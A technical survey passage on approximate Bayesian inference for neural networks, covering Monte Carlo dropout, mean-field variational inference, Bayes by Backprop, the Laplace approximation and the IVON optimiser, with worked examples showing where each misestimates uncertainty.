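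*Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) comes closest to a successor in scale. It systematically studies MCMC on deep non-linear networks, with posteriors of up to millions of dimensions, and concludes that layers of 10,000 units trained on 10,000 examples are within reach. It also found that convergence checks can mislead. In six-layer networks, three different samplers ran for millions of steps and every statistic of the predictions appeared to have settled, but the chains were only metastable and would eventually leave the region they were in. Each chain in the 2021 reference run took about 20 million leapfrog steps, and the evidence that it had converged was of the same kind.

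## Monte Carlo dropout

The HMC reference run for image classification took 61 million epochs. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout takes no more training than a single ordinary network, and often needs no new training because it works on any network already trained with dropout.

Dropout was originally a method for reducing overfitting. At each training step, it sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability $\delta$, the **dropout rate**, usually between 0.1 and 0.5. At test time, practitioners normally switch dropout off, scale the weights down to compensate, and run the network once. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) proposed leaving dropout on at test time.

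### Many passes through one network

To predict for an input $x$, MC dropout runs the network several times, dropping a new random set of units each time, and averages the outputs. These passes replace posterior samples in the formulas that split uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts, so for regression the variance of the outputs across passes estimates the epistemic part.

Prediction time grows linearly with the number of passes, as *Galaxy Morphology Classification* (2026) notes, though the passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots and found that 10 were enough for a reasonable estimate. If the only dropout layer is just before the output, the earlier layers need to be computed only once per input.

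### Dropout training as a variational bound

The procedure would be a heuristic without some reason to treat the passes as posterior samples. Gal and Ghahramani's reason is that dropout training already performs variational inference, which fits a simple distribution $q$ to the posterior by maximising a lower bound on $\log p(\mathcal{D})$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

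KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their $q$ is the distribution that dropout itself induces on the weights. Write $\hat w^{(\ell)}$ for the fitted weight matrix of layer $\ell$. Dropping unit $j$ of the layer below has the same effect as setting column $j$ of that matrix to zero, so a random draw from $q$ is

$$w^{(\ell)} = \hat w^{(\ell)}\,\text{diag}(z_1, z_2, \dots), \qquad z_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } 1-\delta \\ 0 & \text{with probability } \delta. \end{cases}$$

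The entries of $\hat w^{(\ell)}$ are the only things to fit. The first term of the bound is an average over $q$, and a single random draw for each training example estimates it without bias. That estimate is the ordinary training loss with dropout switched on. For a Gaussian prior of variance $v$, the second term comes to roughly $\frac{1-\delta}{2v}\|\hat w\|^2$ plus a constant, because each weight survives with probability $1-\delta$ and pays the prior's penalty only when it does. Changing the sign and dividing by the number of examples $N$ gives

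$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i|x_i,\theta_i) + \frac{1-\delta}{2vN}\|\hat w\|^2, \qquad \theta_i \sim q,$$

which is dropout training with weight decay. With $v = 1/5$, 40,960 images and a dropout rate of 0.1, the penalty is about $0.000055\,\|\hat w\|^2$ per image, a tenth less than the MAP estimate's penalty under the same prior. Gal and Ghahramani stated the result for deep Gaussian processes (stacked distributions over functions), which they approximate with random weight matrices, but the steps are the same.

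The bound is technically flawed because this $q$ puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, to which a Gaussian prior gives probability zero, so the divergence between them is undefined. Gal and Ghahramani avoided this by replacing each point with a very narrow Gaussian, and Gal later tried rounding all weights to a grid instead. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, proved that both approaches lead to the same training objective in the limit, after subtracting a constant that grows to infinity. The constant doesn't depend on the weights, so subtracting it doesn't affect training, but the remaining objective is no longer a lower bound on $\log p(\mathcal{D})$. Hron and colleagues warn that maximising it to choose the prior could favour priors under which the dropout family fits well, which may be why people choose the prior by validation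 error instead.

The derivation justifies treating dropout training as optimisation over a family of distributions, but it does not show whether any member of that family resembles the posterior.

### One weight and any amount of data

The smallest possible model answers part of that question. Take $y = \theta x$ plus noise of variance 1, with a true slope of 2, every input equal to 1, and a dropout rate of 0.1. Most software divides the surviving units by the keep probability, 0.9 here, so that the average output stays the same. A pass then gives $w/0.9$ with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. If the labels average 2, the expected squared error is, up to a constant,

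$$\frac{w^2}{0.9} - 4w,$$

which is smallest at $w = 1.8$. Nine passes in ten therefore predict 2, which is right, and one in ten predicts 0. The mean prediction is 1.8 and its variance is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 2^2 = 0.36$. The number of examples has dropped out of the calculation.

The exact posterior variance is $1/(n + 1/v)$ for $n$ examples, or about $1/n$. With a prior variance of 1, and the matching weight decay for dropout, the two compare as follows:

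| Examples | Exact mean | Exact variance | Dropout mean | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 0.091 | 1.64 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 0.0099 | 1.78 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.0001 | 1.80 | 0.36 |

MC dropout is overconfident after one example and far too uncertain after a hundred. Its variance increases with more data because the prior has less influence on the weight. At 10,000 examples, its mean differs from the correct value by 20 standard deviations of the exact posterior.

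The error is easy to miss in a benchmark. Dropout's epistemic variance is 3,600 times too large, but after adding the noise variance, the total is 1.36, only modestly above the exact posterior's 1.0001.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the general case of $K$ weights whose inputs are all 1, trained to predict labels with mean $\bar y$:

$$\text{Var}(f) = \frac{K\,\delta(1-\delta)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-\delta) + \delta\big)^2}.$$

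With one weight this gives 0.36 again. In wide networks the bias in the mean becomes negligible and the variance shrinks roughly as $1/K$, but the variance doesn't depend on $n$ or on the noise in the labels. With 500 weights and labels averaging 10, the formula gives a variance of 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at 0.5. Verdoja and Kyrki measured 0.058 and 0.214 in trained networks. When they made the labels much noisier, these values rose only to 0.076 and 0.249.

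The factor $\bar y^2$ makes the uncertainty depend on the zero point of the label scale. In this model, recording a temperature as 293 kelvin instead of 20 degrees Celsius would make the reported standard deviation almost 15 times larger. Non-linear networks behaved similarly when the last layer had no bias term. When the labels were scattered around a constant, adding a bias let the network store the constant in it and set the weights to zero, so the variance vanished.

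Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, for any architecture, copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged if the dropout rate and regulariser stay fixed. This can impair an agent that learns by trial and error. They consider an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions, one slightly better than the other, using a single random dropout pass each time. However much the agent has learned, there is a fixed chance that a pass drops every unit used to estimate the better action's value, so it keeps choosing the worse action at a constant rate. With exact posterior sampling, it would make that mistake less and less often.

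### Modes that the data did not put there

Gal and Ghahramani presented their $q$ as highly multimodal, but Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the modes are an artefact of the design. If dropout acts separately on two weights with fitted values $(a, b)$, $q$ consists of four spikes, at $(a,b)$, $(a,0)$, $(0,b)$ and $(0,0)$. With $P$ weights there are $2^P$ spikes, and the $P$ fitted values determine all of their positions. The spikes therefore appear even when the true posterior has one peak, and they can't be positioned independently to match a posterior with two.

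The spread comes from the dropout rate. At a rate of zero the spikes merge into the MAP estimate, and at a rate of one all the probability sits at the origin. The user picks a rate in between, typically one that gives good accuracy. Le Folgoc and colleagues therefore suggest that dropout instead changes the model, giving every weight an on/off switch with a prior probability of being on. Training then finds a single best value for the weights but leaves the switches at their prior instead of updating them on the data. This reading would explain why the one-weight model's variance does not shrink.

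They also tested the method on a problem with a known posterior, a curve built from ten bumps with random heights. Dropout gave 1,024 possible curves, none of them the true one, so the true curve had probability zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with 3.19 for independent Gaussians and 0.84 for the best Gaussian with correlations. Any finite set of weight settings, including the 720 HMC samples, would also have infinite divergence, so this result is much weaker evidence against dropout than their argument about where the spikes lie.

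"Multimodal" is also misleading as a description of the functions the network computes. Fort and others, whose work Gillis and Trappenberg cite, found that the networks sampled by dropout stay close to one fitted solution, within a single mode of the loss landscape, and make highly correlated predictions.

### Gaps between clusters of data

The one-weight model can't show whether dropout at least assigns more uncertainty to the right inputs. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and no dropout on the inputs, it often can't. Given fixed first-layer weights, the output is a sum of hidden units $\phi(a_i(x))$ times independent random weights $w_i$, plus a bias $b$, so

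$$\text{Var}\,f(x) = \sum_i \text{Var}(w_i)\,\phi(a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}(b).$$

Each $a_i$ is linear in $x$, and the square of a ReLU of a linear function is convex, meaning that its graph between any two points never rises above the straight line joining them. Sums of convex functions are also convex, so the variance between two clusters of training data can't exceed the larger of the variances at the clusters, whatever the optimiser, prior or dropout rate. The variance can still grow as inputs move outwards, which fits Gal and Ghahramani's finding that a ReLU network's uncertainty grew when they extrapolated a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

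HMC on the same kind of network, with 50 hidden units and two clusters of data, gave a much larger variance in the gap between the clusters, as did a Gaussian process representing the infinitely wide network. The failure therefore comes from the approximation, not the model.

Foong and colleagues also proved that dropout with two hidden layers can match any continuous variance function as closely as desired, which removes the obstacle in principle. But training didn't find such solutions. Dropout's standard deviations between the clusters were often about ten times too small, and extra layers didn't help. Even when they initialised the network with the right variance, it didn't keep that variance after further training on the dropout objective.

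### The December 2025 tests

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested the same property on data generated from a known curve, a sine wave plus a random quadratic, over inputs from −1.3 to 1.3. They trained on 15, 50 or 150 points, with no inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, with a dropout rate of 0.15 on both layers.

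The first baseline was a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel, which makes nearby inputs have similar outputs. Its posterior has an exact formula once the kernel settings are fixed, and these were chosen by maximising the marginal likelihood. The second baseline was a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of tanh units, Gaussian priors on the weights and a Gamma prior on the noise, whose posterior was sampled with the No-U-Turn Sampler.

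Both baselines were confident near the data and uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout network's variance was nearly constant everywhere, at all three dataset sizes. With the larger noise it rose by a similar amount everywhere, so the gap still didn't stand out. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the middle of the data, the Gaussian process had high variance in the hole. The dropout network's variance was flat, even though its errors in the hole were large. The researchers trained the dropout network on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500 so that the two would fit the training data about equally well.

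Repeating the training from four random seeds changed the mean prediction, but the variance stayed flat. Pooling the predictions from several seeds gave a profile closer to the baselines, because networks trained from different starting points disagree most where there are no data. Pooling networks trained without dropout, which amounts to a deep ensemble, brought the profile closer still.

The study is small and kept the dropout rate fixed. Its sampled network used tanh units and its dropout network used ReLU, so the study doesn't compare dropout with the exact posterior of the same model. The researchers call for further experiments before anyone rejects the method outright. But the earlier comparison by Foong and colleagues used matching networks and found the same failure in the gap, so different activation functions are unlikely to explain it.

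### Tuning and learning the dropout rate

Defenders of MC dropout, including Gal, accept that a fixed dropout rate is a problem. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) call it a degeneracy, because a network with a fixed rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking the weights it needs to fit the data.

One way to choose the dropout rate is to try several and keep the one that does best on validation data. The choice matters a lot. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, a small network with a rate of 0.01 was 10.3 points more accurate on training images than on test images. At 0.1 the gap was 1.4 points, and at 0.2 the network was 7.7 points less accurate on training images than on test images. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, even 0.1 performed badly, and the researchers settled on 0.05.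 Searching separately for each layer quickly takes too much compute in a large network, and a search can't keep up when an agent's dataset is constantly growing.

Concrete dropout learns the rates by gradient descent along with the weights. The bound contains a term that ordinary dropout can ignore because it depends only on the rate. For a layer with $K$ inputs, the penalty becomes

$$\frac{1-\delta}{2v}\|\hat w\|^2 - K\,\mathcal{H}(\delta), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\delta) = -\delta\log\delta - (1-\delta)\log(1-\delta).$$

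The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ pushes the rate towards 0.5, and more strongly in larger layers, while the fit to the data pushes it towards zero as examples accumulate. Since nobody can differentiate through a coin flip, Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth version. They draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

$$\tilde z = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} + \log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

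with $t = 0.1$, and multiply the unit by $1 - \tilde z$. At a rate of 0.1, $u = 0.95$ gives $\tilde z = 0.999$ and drops the unit, while $u = 0.5$ gives practically zero and keeps it.

On data from a noisy straight line, the learned dropout rates started near 0.5 with 10 points and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and epistemic uncertainty fell with them. In a task where an agent balances a pendulum, the rates dropped as the agent gathered experience, and it earned as much reward as an agent with a hand-tuned rate. A large network for labelling road scenes improved only marginally on the standard overlap score, from 67.2 to 67.4, but its calibration also improved, and the method avoided a search for good dropout rates that could take weeks.

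Learning the rate restores the dependence on data, but it doesn't restore the right variance. In the one-weight model the calculation is short. The best rate under the new objective satisfies

$$\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} = \frac{2n^2}{n+1}.$$

With 10 examples, the learned dropout rate is about $10^{-8}$ and the variance of the prediction is about $4 \times 10^{-8}$, far below the exact value of 0.091. The model is now almost certain, whereas with a fixed rate it was too uncertain. Dropout can represent uncertainty about this weight only by sometimes setting it to zero, and ten observations near 2 make zero very unlikely. The effect is less extreme in layers with many units, because dropping one unit changes the output little. Still, Osband and colleagues point out that Concrete dropout has no guarantee about its error relative to exact inference. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration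 for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) adds that Concrete dropout learns one rate per layer, not a distribution for each weight.

### Ranking cases without trusting the number

Many uses need only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty. In an example from Gal and Ghahramani, a post office could have a machine read the zip codes it is sure of and pass the rest to a person. If every variance is wrong by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change, and the same letters go to the person. Gal and Ghahramani also rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps and ran a trained network 100 times on each version. The predicted class went from 1 to 5 to 7. Around the changeover, the probabilities from different passes covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so those images would be sent for checking. *When to ASK* (2026) similarly uses MC dropout to decide when a reinforcement-learning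 agent should ask a language model for help, and says the trigger doesn't need precise calibration.

This defence fails when the ranking is wrong. A flat variance can't distinguish inputs that lie in a gap in the training data. Foong and colleagues tested the effect on a ship propulsion dataset. They started each method with five labelled points and added fifty more, one at a time, each time choosing the point with the highest predictive variance. With one hidden layer, dropout gave a test error of 0.69, against 0.22 when points were chosen at random. With three layers, dropout did slightly better than random selection, with an error of 0.38 against 0.43. Exact inference in the infinitely wide network gave 0.04, against 0.12 for random selection. Foong and colleagues chose this dataset because approximate methods had already failed on it, so the results don't show how often the ranking fails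 this badly.

MC dropout does better on familiar data. Across ten regression datasets, Gal and Ghahramani's method had a better test log-likelihood than both an earlier form of variational inference and probabilistic backpropagation. On Boston house prices, removing dropout lowered the log-likelihood from −2.46 to −2.59. In an example in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), MC dropout cut the calibration error by around 40% compared with the same network without dropout. Gillis and Trappenberg report that it generally does worse than deep ensembles when the test data shift, but that it remains a common baseline and a light option when computing power is limited. A team that already has a dropout network can try it by running some extra forward passes. The team can then check how well the uncertainty estimates rank the network's mistakes on held-out data, though this doesn't test them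 on unfamiliar inputs.

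## Variational inference

MC dropout is variational inference with an unusual approximating distribution, whose spread comes mostly from the dropout rate. The usual form of variational inference gives every weight its own Gaussian and learns each width from the data. This fixes problems specific to dropout, such as a variance that doesn't shrink as data accumulate. But the true posterior is rarely a product of independent Gaussians, and longer training doesn't remove the resulting error.

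### The evidence lower bound

The goal is to find the distribution $q(\theta)$, within some chosen family, with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence to the posterior. Nobody can compute that divergence directly, because it contains the posterior. Bayes' rule separates out the unknown part:

$$\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta|\mathcal{D})\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(\theta) - \log p(\mathcal{D}|\theta) - \log p(\theta)\big] + \log p(\mathcal{D}).$$

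Rearranging gives

$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}|\theta)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{ELBO}} + \text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta|\mathcal{D})\big).$$

The left side is the same for every $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the first part lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. Since a divergence is never negative, the first part is also a lower bound on $\log p(\mathcal{D})$, the log evidence, and is called the **evidence lower bound** (ELBO). It rises as $q$ fits the data better and falls as $q$ moves away from the prior.

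The ELBO alone doesn't show how far $q$ is from the posterior, because that also requires $\log p(\mathcal{D})$. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) estimates $\log p(\mathcal{D})$ by Monte Carlo on a small problem, which is feasible because the data are generated from the network's own prior. Subtracting the ELBO from this estimate gives the divergence. For every method in the comparison, the approximation got worse as label noise decreased.

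### Bayes by Backprop

The **mean-field Gaussian** family treats the weights as independent, with a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each. With a Gaussian prior of variance $v$, the penalty has a formula:

$$\text{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j\left[\frac{\sigma_j^2 + \mu_j^2}{v} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma_j^2}{v}\right].$$

The fit term is an average over random weights, and its gradient is the difficult part. Bayes by Backprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues, moves the randomness into a separate variable so that ordinary backpropagation works. With $M$ minibatches per epoch, each step goes as follows:

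1. Draw a standard Gaussian number $\varepsilon_j$ for every weight.
2. Set $\theta_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\varepsilon_j$.
3. Run the minibatch through the network with these weights and backpropagate the summed loss, which gives a gradient $g_j$ for each weight.
4. Take a descent step on $\mu_j$ using the gradient $g_j + \mu_j/(Mv)$, and on $\sigma_j$ using $g_j\varepsilon_j + (\sigma_j/v - 1/\sigma_j)/M$.

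In practice the optimiser stores a number $\rho_j$ and computes $\sigma_j = \log(1+e^{\rho_j})$, which is always positive. Blundell and colleagues also estimated the penalty from the random draw instead of using the formula, so that they could use priors that have no such formula.

The width $\sigma_j$ settles where its gradient is zero. Summed over an epoch, the average of $g_j\varepsilon_j$ equals $\sigma_j$ times the curvature of the total loss along weight $j$, so the gradient is zero when $1/\sigma_j^2$ equals the curvature plus $1/v$. For the one-weight model of the previous section, the curvature with $n$ examples is $n$, so the variance is $1/(n + 1/v)$, which is the exact posterior variance.

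The method stores twice as many parameters as ordinary training and needs one forward and backward pass per step, but training takes longer than this suggests. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) measured the time with LoRA, which fine-tunes a language model by training only small add-on matrices. Bayes by Backprop took 4.19 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and a deep ensemble took 3 times as long. As with MC dropout, prediction takes several passes.

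### Two correlated weights

The one-weight model has no correlations to miss. Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, work out what happens when the posterior is a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$. The best independent Gaussians have the right means, and their variances are

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}}.$$

The fitted variance of weight $i$, $1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}$, is the variance that the weight would have if all the other weights were fixed, which is never larger than its true variance. Suppose two weights have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, which is slightly milder than Neal's ridge. Then $(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii} = 1/(1 - 0.81)$, and each fitted variance is 0.19.

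| Quantity | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
|---|---|---|
| Either weight | 1 | 0.19 |
| Sum of the weights | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Difference of the weights | 0.2 | 0.38 |

The variances shrink because the divergence averages $\log(q/p)$ over $q$, where $p$ is the posterior density. The divergence becomes very large if $q$ puts probability where the posterior has almost none. The posterior here is a narrow diagonal ridge, and a round distribution has to be small to stay mostly inside it. The fitted $q$ is therefore too narrow along the ridge and too wide across it.

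With more weights, the error across the ridge can get much worse. Suppose a model has 100 weights with prior variance 1, inputs that all equal 1, and 100 labels with noise variance 1. The data determine the sum of the weights well but carry no information about how that sum is divided among them. The exact variance of the prediction at the training input is $100/10{,}001$, or about 0.01. The mean-field variance of each weight is $1/101$, so the prediction's variance is 0.99, about 99 times too large. For the difference between two weights, the exact variance is 2 and the mean-field variance is 0.02.

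For inputs near the data, the MAP estimate would be better, because its variance of zero is much closer to 0.01 than 0.99 is. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) finds the same pattern in high dimensions, where the mean-field solution at temperature 1 performs far worse than MAP and a much lower temperature recovers the exact predictions. In the example, $T = 0.01$ would do this at the training input but make the variance of the difference 10,000 times too small.

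A variational approximation can have a high ELBO and still underestimate the variance of the weights. Margossian and Saul consider weights that all have the same correlation with one another. As the number of weights grows, the divergence per weight goes to zero, but each fitted variance remains too small by a constant factor. With a correlation of 0.9, the divergence per weight falls from 0.415 for two weights to 0.029 for 100. For those 100 weights, the fitted variance of the sum is 10, while the true variance is 9,010.

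### One mode, and the optimiser

A Gaussian with full covariance could fit the ridge, but it still has only one peak. If the posterior has two equal, well-separated modes, the best Gaussian covers only one of them. When $q$ matches one mode perfectly, its density is twice the posterior's wherever it has any probability, so the divergence is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both modes would put much of its probability in the nearly empty region between them, which can add thousands to the divergence.

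Missing the mode does no harm if it is a reordered copy of the same network. But if its networks make different predictions, the average leaves out half of the posterior, even though the divergence has increased by only 0.69.

Optimisation adds a further error when training stops short of the best member of the variational family, often because the gradients are noisy. More computation reduces only this error, so it is useful to distinguish it from the others. One way is to start training from a good approximation. If further training raises the ELBO but makes the predictions worse, the problem comes from the family and objective rather than the optimiser.

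### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Correlations between weights matter most in the gaps between training points. Suppose a network with one ReLU unit, $v\,\phi(x - c)$, where $v$ now stands for the output weight, must pass through $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The settings $c=0$, $v=1$ and $c=0.5$, $v=2$ both fit these points, but at $x = 0.5$ the first predicts 0.5 and the second predicts 0. A posterior that mixes the two is therefore certain at the data and uncertain in between. If $c$ and $v$ vary independently, as they do in a mean-field distribution, the mixture also includes $c=0$, $v=2$, which predicts 2 at $x=1$. A mean-field distribution therefore can't represent the uncertainty in the gap without adding error at the data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) makes this argument with two ReLU units.

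Foong and colleagues proved a general version for one hidden layer of ReLU units. If two inputs lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, then at any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the mean-field variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. If the variance is 0.01 at each cluster, it can't exceed 0.02 at such a point, whatever the prior or optimiser. The theorem covers only certain lines, but practitioners usually centre their data at zero, so the origin often lies in the gap between two clusters, where HMC was much less certain.

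With two hidden layers the restriction disappears, which can be proved by constructing a solution. The last hidden layer has two units. One computes the desired mean, up to a constant. The other computes $\sqrt{h(x)}$, where $h(x)$ is the desired variance. Its output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, so the product of the unit and its weight has variance $h(x)$. Every other weight is almost fixed.

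As with dropout, training doesn't find such solutions. When Foong and colleagues ran the check described above, starting from an approximation with the right variance in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed that variance. A likely reason is that nearly fixed weights incur a large penalty. Each weight whose Gaussian is 100 times narrower than the prior adds at least 4.1 to the penalty, so fixing the 2,500 weights between two layers of 50 units would add over 10,000, far more than a better fit to a small dataset can offset.

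This matters when the variance is used to choose which data to collect. In the ship propulsion experiment from the previous section, mean-field networks with one hidden layer had a test error of 0.94 when trained on points chosen by their variance, and 0.15 when trained on random points. A model that always predicts the average has an error of about 1. The chosen points missed every cluster near the centre of the data. With four layers, the error was 0.31 with chosen points and 0.32 with random points, so using the uncertainty estimates no longer did harm but gave almost no benefit.

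### Does depth replace correlation?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that deep networks need less correlation between individual weights, because multiplying layers together creates correlation in the product. For example, let $a$ have mean 0 and variance 1, and let $b_1$ and $b_2$ each have mean 0.949 and variance 0.1, all independent. The products $ab_1$ and $ab_2$ then have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, which two independent weights in a single layer could not represent. They prove that three layers of independent weights in a linear network can produce a correlation between any two entries of the product matrix, and that a wide enough network with two hidden layers and independent weights can match any posterior predictive, under mild conditions.

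They tested the idea with HMC on networks of about 1,000 weights that separate two crescent-shaped classes. For each depth, they took samples from a single mode and fitted two Gaussians to them, one with correlations between weights and one without. Dropping the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but only slightly worse in deep ones. This is direct evidence about the shape of the posterior, but only around one mode and for tiny networks. The test also measures distance in weight space, whereas Foong and colleagues point out that their own tests compare predictions.

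The evidence from large networks is weaker than Farquhar and colleagues suggest. On ImageNet, they compared versions of SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, with and without correlations between weights. They call the version without correlations marginally worse. Its accuracy was about the same, but its calibration error was about twice as large, at 0.046 against 0.020 for one network and 0.057 against 0.028 for another.

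Depth makes a good mean-field approximation possible, but training with the ELBO often doesn't find it. Training can also partly succeed. After a search over temperatures from 0.1 to 100, a mean-field network with three hidden layers in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) was clearly more uncertain between clusters than near them, though less so than HMC.

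### The Laplace approximation

The **Laplace approximation** also produces a Gaussian, but it starts from an ordinary trained network. At the MAP estimate the slope of the log posterior is zero, so a Taylor expansion leaves the curvature as the leading term:

$$\log p(\theta|\mathcal{D}) \approx \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})^\top \Lambda\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}}),$$

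where $\Lambda$ is minus the matrix of second derivatives. The approximation is then $\mathcal{N}(\theta_{\text{MAP}}, \Lambda^{-1})$. For the ridge-shaped posterior this is exact, including the correlation of 0.9. Storing $\Lambda$ is the obstacle, since a ResNet-20 with 272,000 weights needs 74 billion entries. Keeping only the diagonal brings back the mean-field variance of 0.19. A common compromise, which Arbel and colleagues credit to Ritter and others, builds each layer's covariance from two much smaller matrices. *Laplace Redux* (2021) reports results on par with other approximations, typically at much lower cost.

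The full Laplace approximation has an error because it uses the curvature at only one point. For the model $y = \theta^2 x$ with prior variance 1 and noise variance 1, two observations of $y = 0$ at $x = 1$ give a log posterior of $-\theta^4 - \theta^2/2$ plus a constant. The data term has no curvature at the peak, $\theta = 0$, so the Laplace variance is 1, the same as with no data.

| Method | Variance of $\theta$ | Mean prediction at $x = 1$ |
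|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Best variational Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Laplace, sampled | 1 | 1 |
| MAP | 0 | 0 |

Variational inference averages the curvature over the width of $q$, so it accounts for the steep walls on either side. Samples from the Laplace approximation land on those walls and fit the training data badly. The same happens in real networks, where *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) explains that the non-linearity pushes the average prediction away from the MAP prediction.

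The usual remedy is to replace the network by its tangent at the MAP estimate:

$$f(x) \approx f_{\text{MAP}}(x) + J(x)\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}}), \qquad \text{Var}\,f(x) = J(x)\,\Lambda^{-1}J(x)^\top,$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. This keeps the mean prediction at the MAP value, but it changes the model. In the example $J = 0$ at the peak, so the linearised prediction is 0 with no uncertainty. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) notes that linearised Laplace nevertheless predicts better than consistent Monte Carlo approximations of the posterior predictive, which are too diffuse.

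*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) explains that the approximation also depends on the model's parameterisation. Two parameterisations of the same function have different curvatures at the same solution, so the approximation gives them different uncertainties.

### IVON and large networks

For years variational inference did not scale to large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, changed this with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It costs about as much per step as Adam, the standard optimiser, because it obtains the variances from quantities that training computes anyway. Each step draws weights $\theta$ from $q$, computes the minibatch gradient $\hat g$ of the average loss, and estimates the curvature along each weight as

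$$\hat h = \hat g\,\frac{\theta - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

For a quadratic loss $\frac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, the gradient is $h\theta$, and the average of this expression is exactly $h$. IVON keeps a running average $h$ of the estimates, divides the gradient step for the mean by $h + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the weight decay, and sets

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}.$$

With $\lambda$ equal to the number of training examples $N$, this is the same optimum as in Bayes by Backprop, so on the ridge it would again give 0.19. IVON reduces the optimisation error but uses the same variational family.

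Variational inference can improve test performance. Shen and colleagues used it to train a GPT-2 model with 773 million weights from scratch and reached a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) of 12.6, against 13.0 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Their ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was 77.5% accurate, against 76.6% with plain stochastic gradient descent. The mean weights alone gave 77.3%, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from finding a better single network. Averaging over 64 draws of the weights mainly improved calibration, cutting the calibration error from 0.035 to 0.022.

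*Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (Cong, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) compares IVON with a Laplace approximation and with BLoB, a variant of Bayes by Backprop, on the language model Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned on six sets of commonsense questions. The table gives averages over the six sets.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7% | 1.74 |
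| Laplace, linearised | 79.2% | 8.2% | 0.55 |
| BLoB, 10 draws | 78.4% | 5.4% | 0.52 |
| IVON, mean weights | 80.8% | 13.3% | 0.80 |
| IVON, 10 draws | 80.7% | 10.1% | 0.65 |

IVON was the most accurate, but BLoB had about half its calibration error, and both BLoB and Laplace had lower log loss. Averaging over draws again did not improve IVON's accuracy. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) found a similar result in one comparison, with 89.02% accuracy using the mean and 88.93% averaging eight draws.

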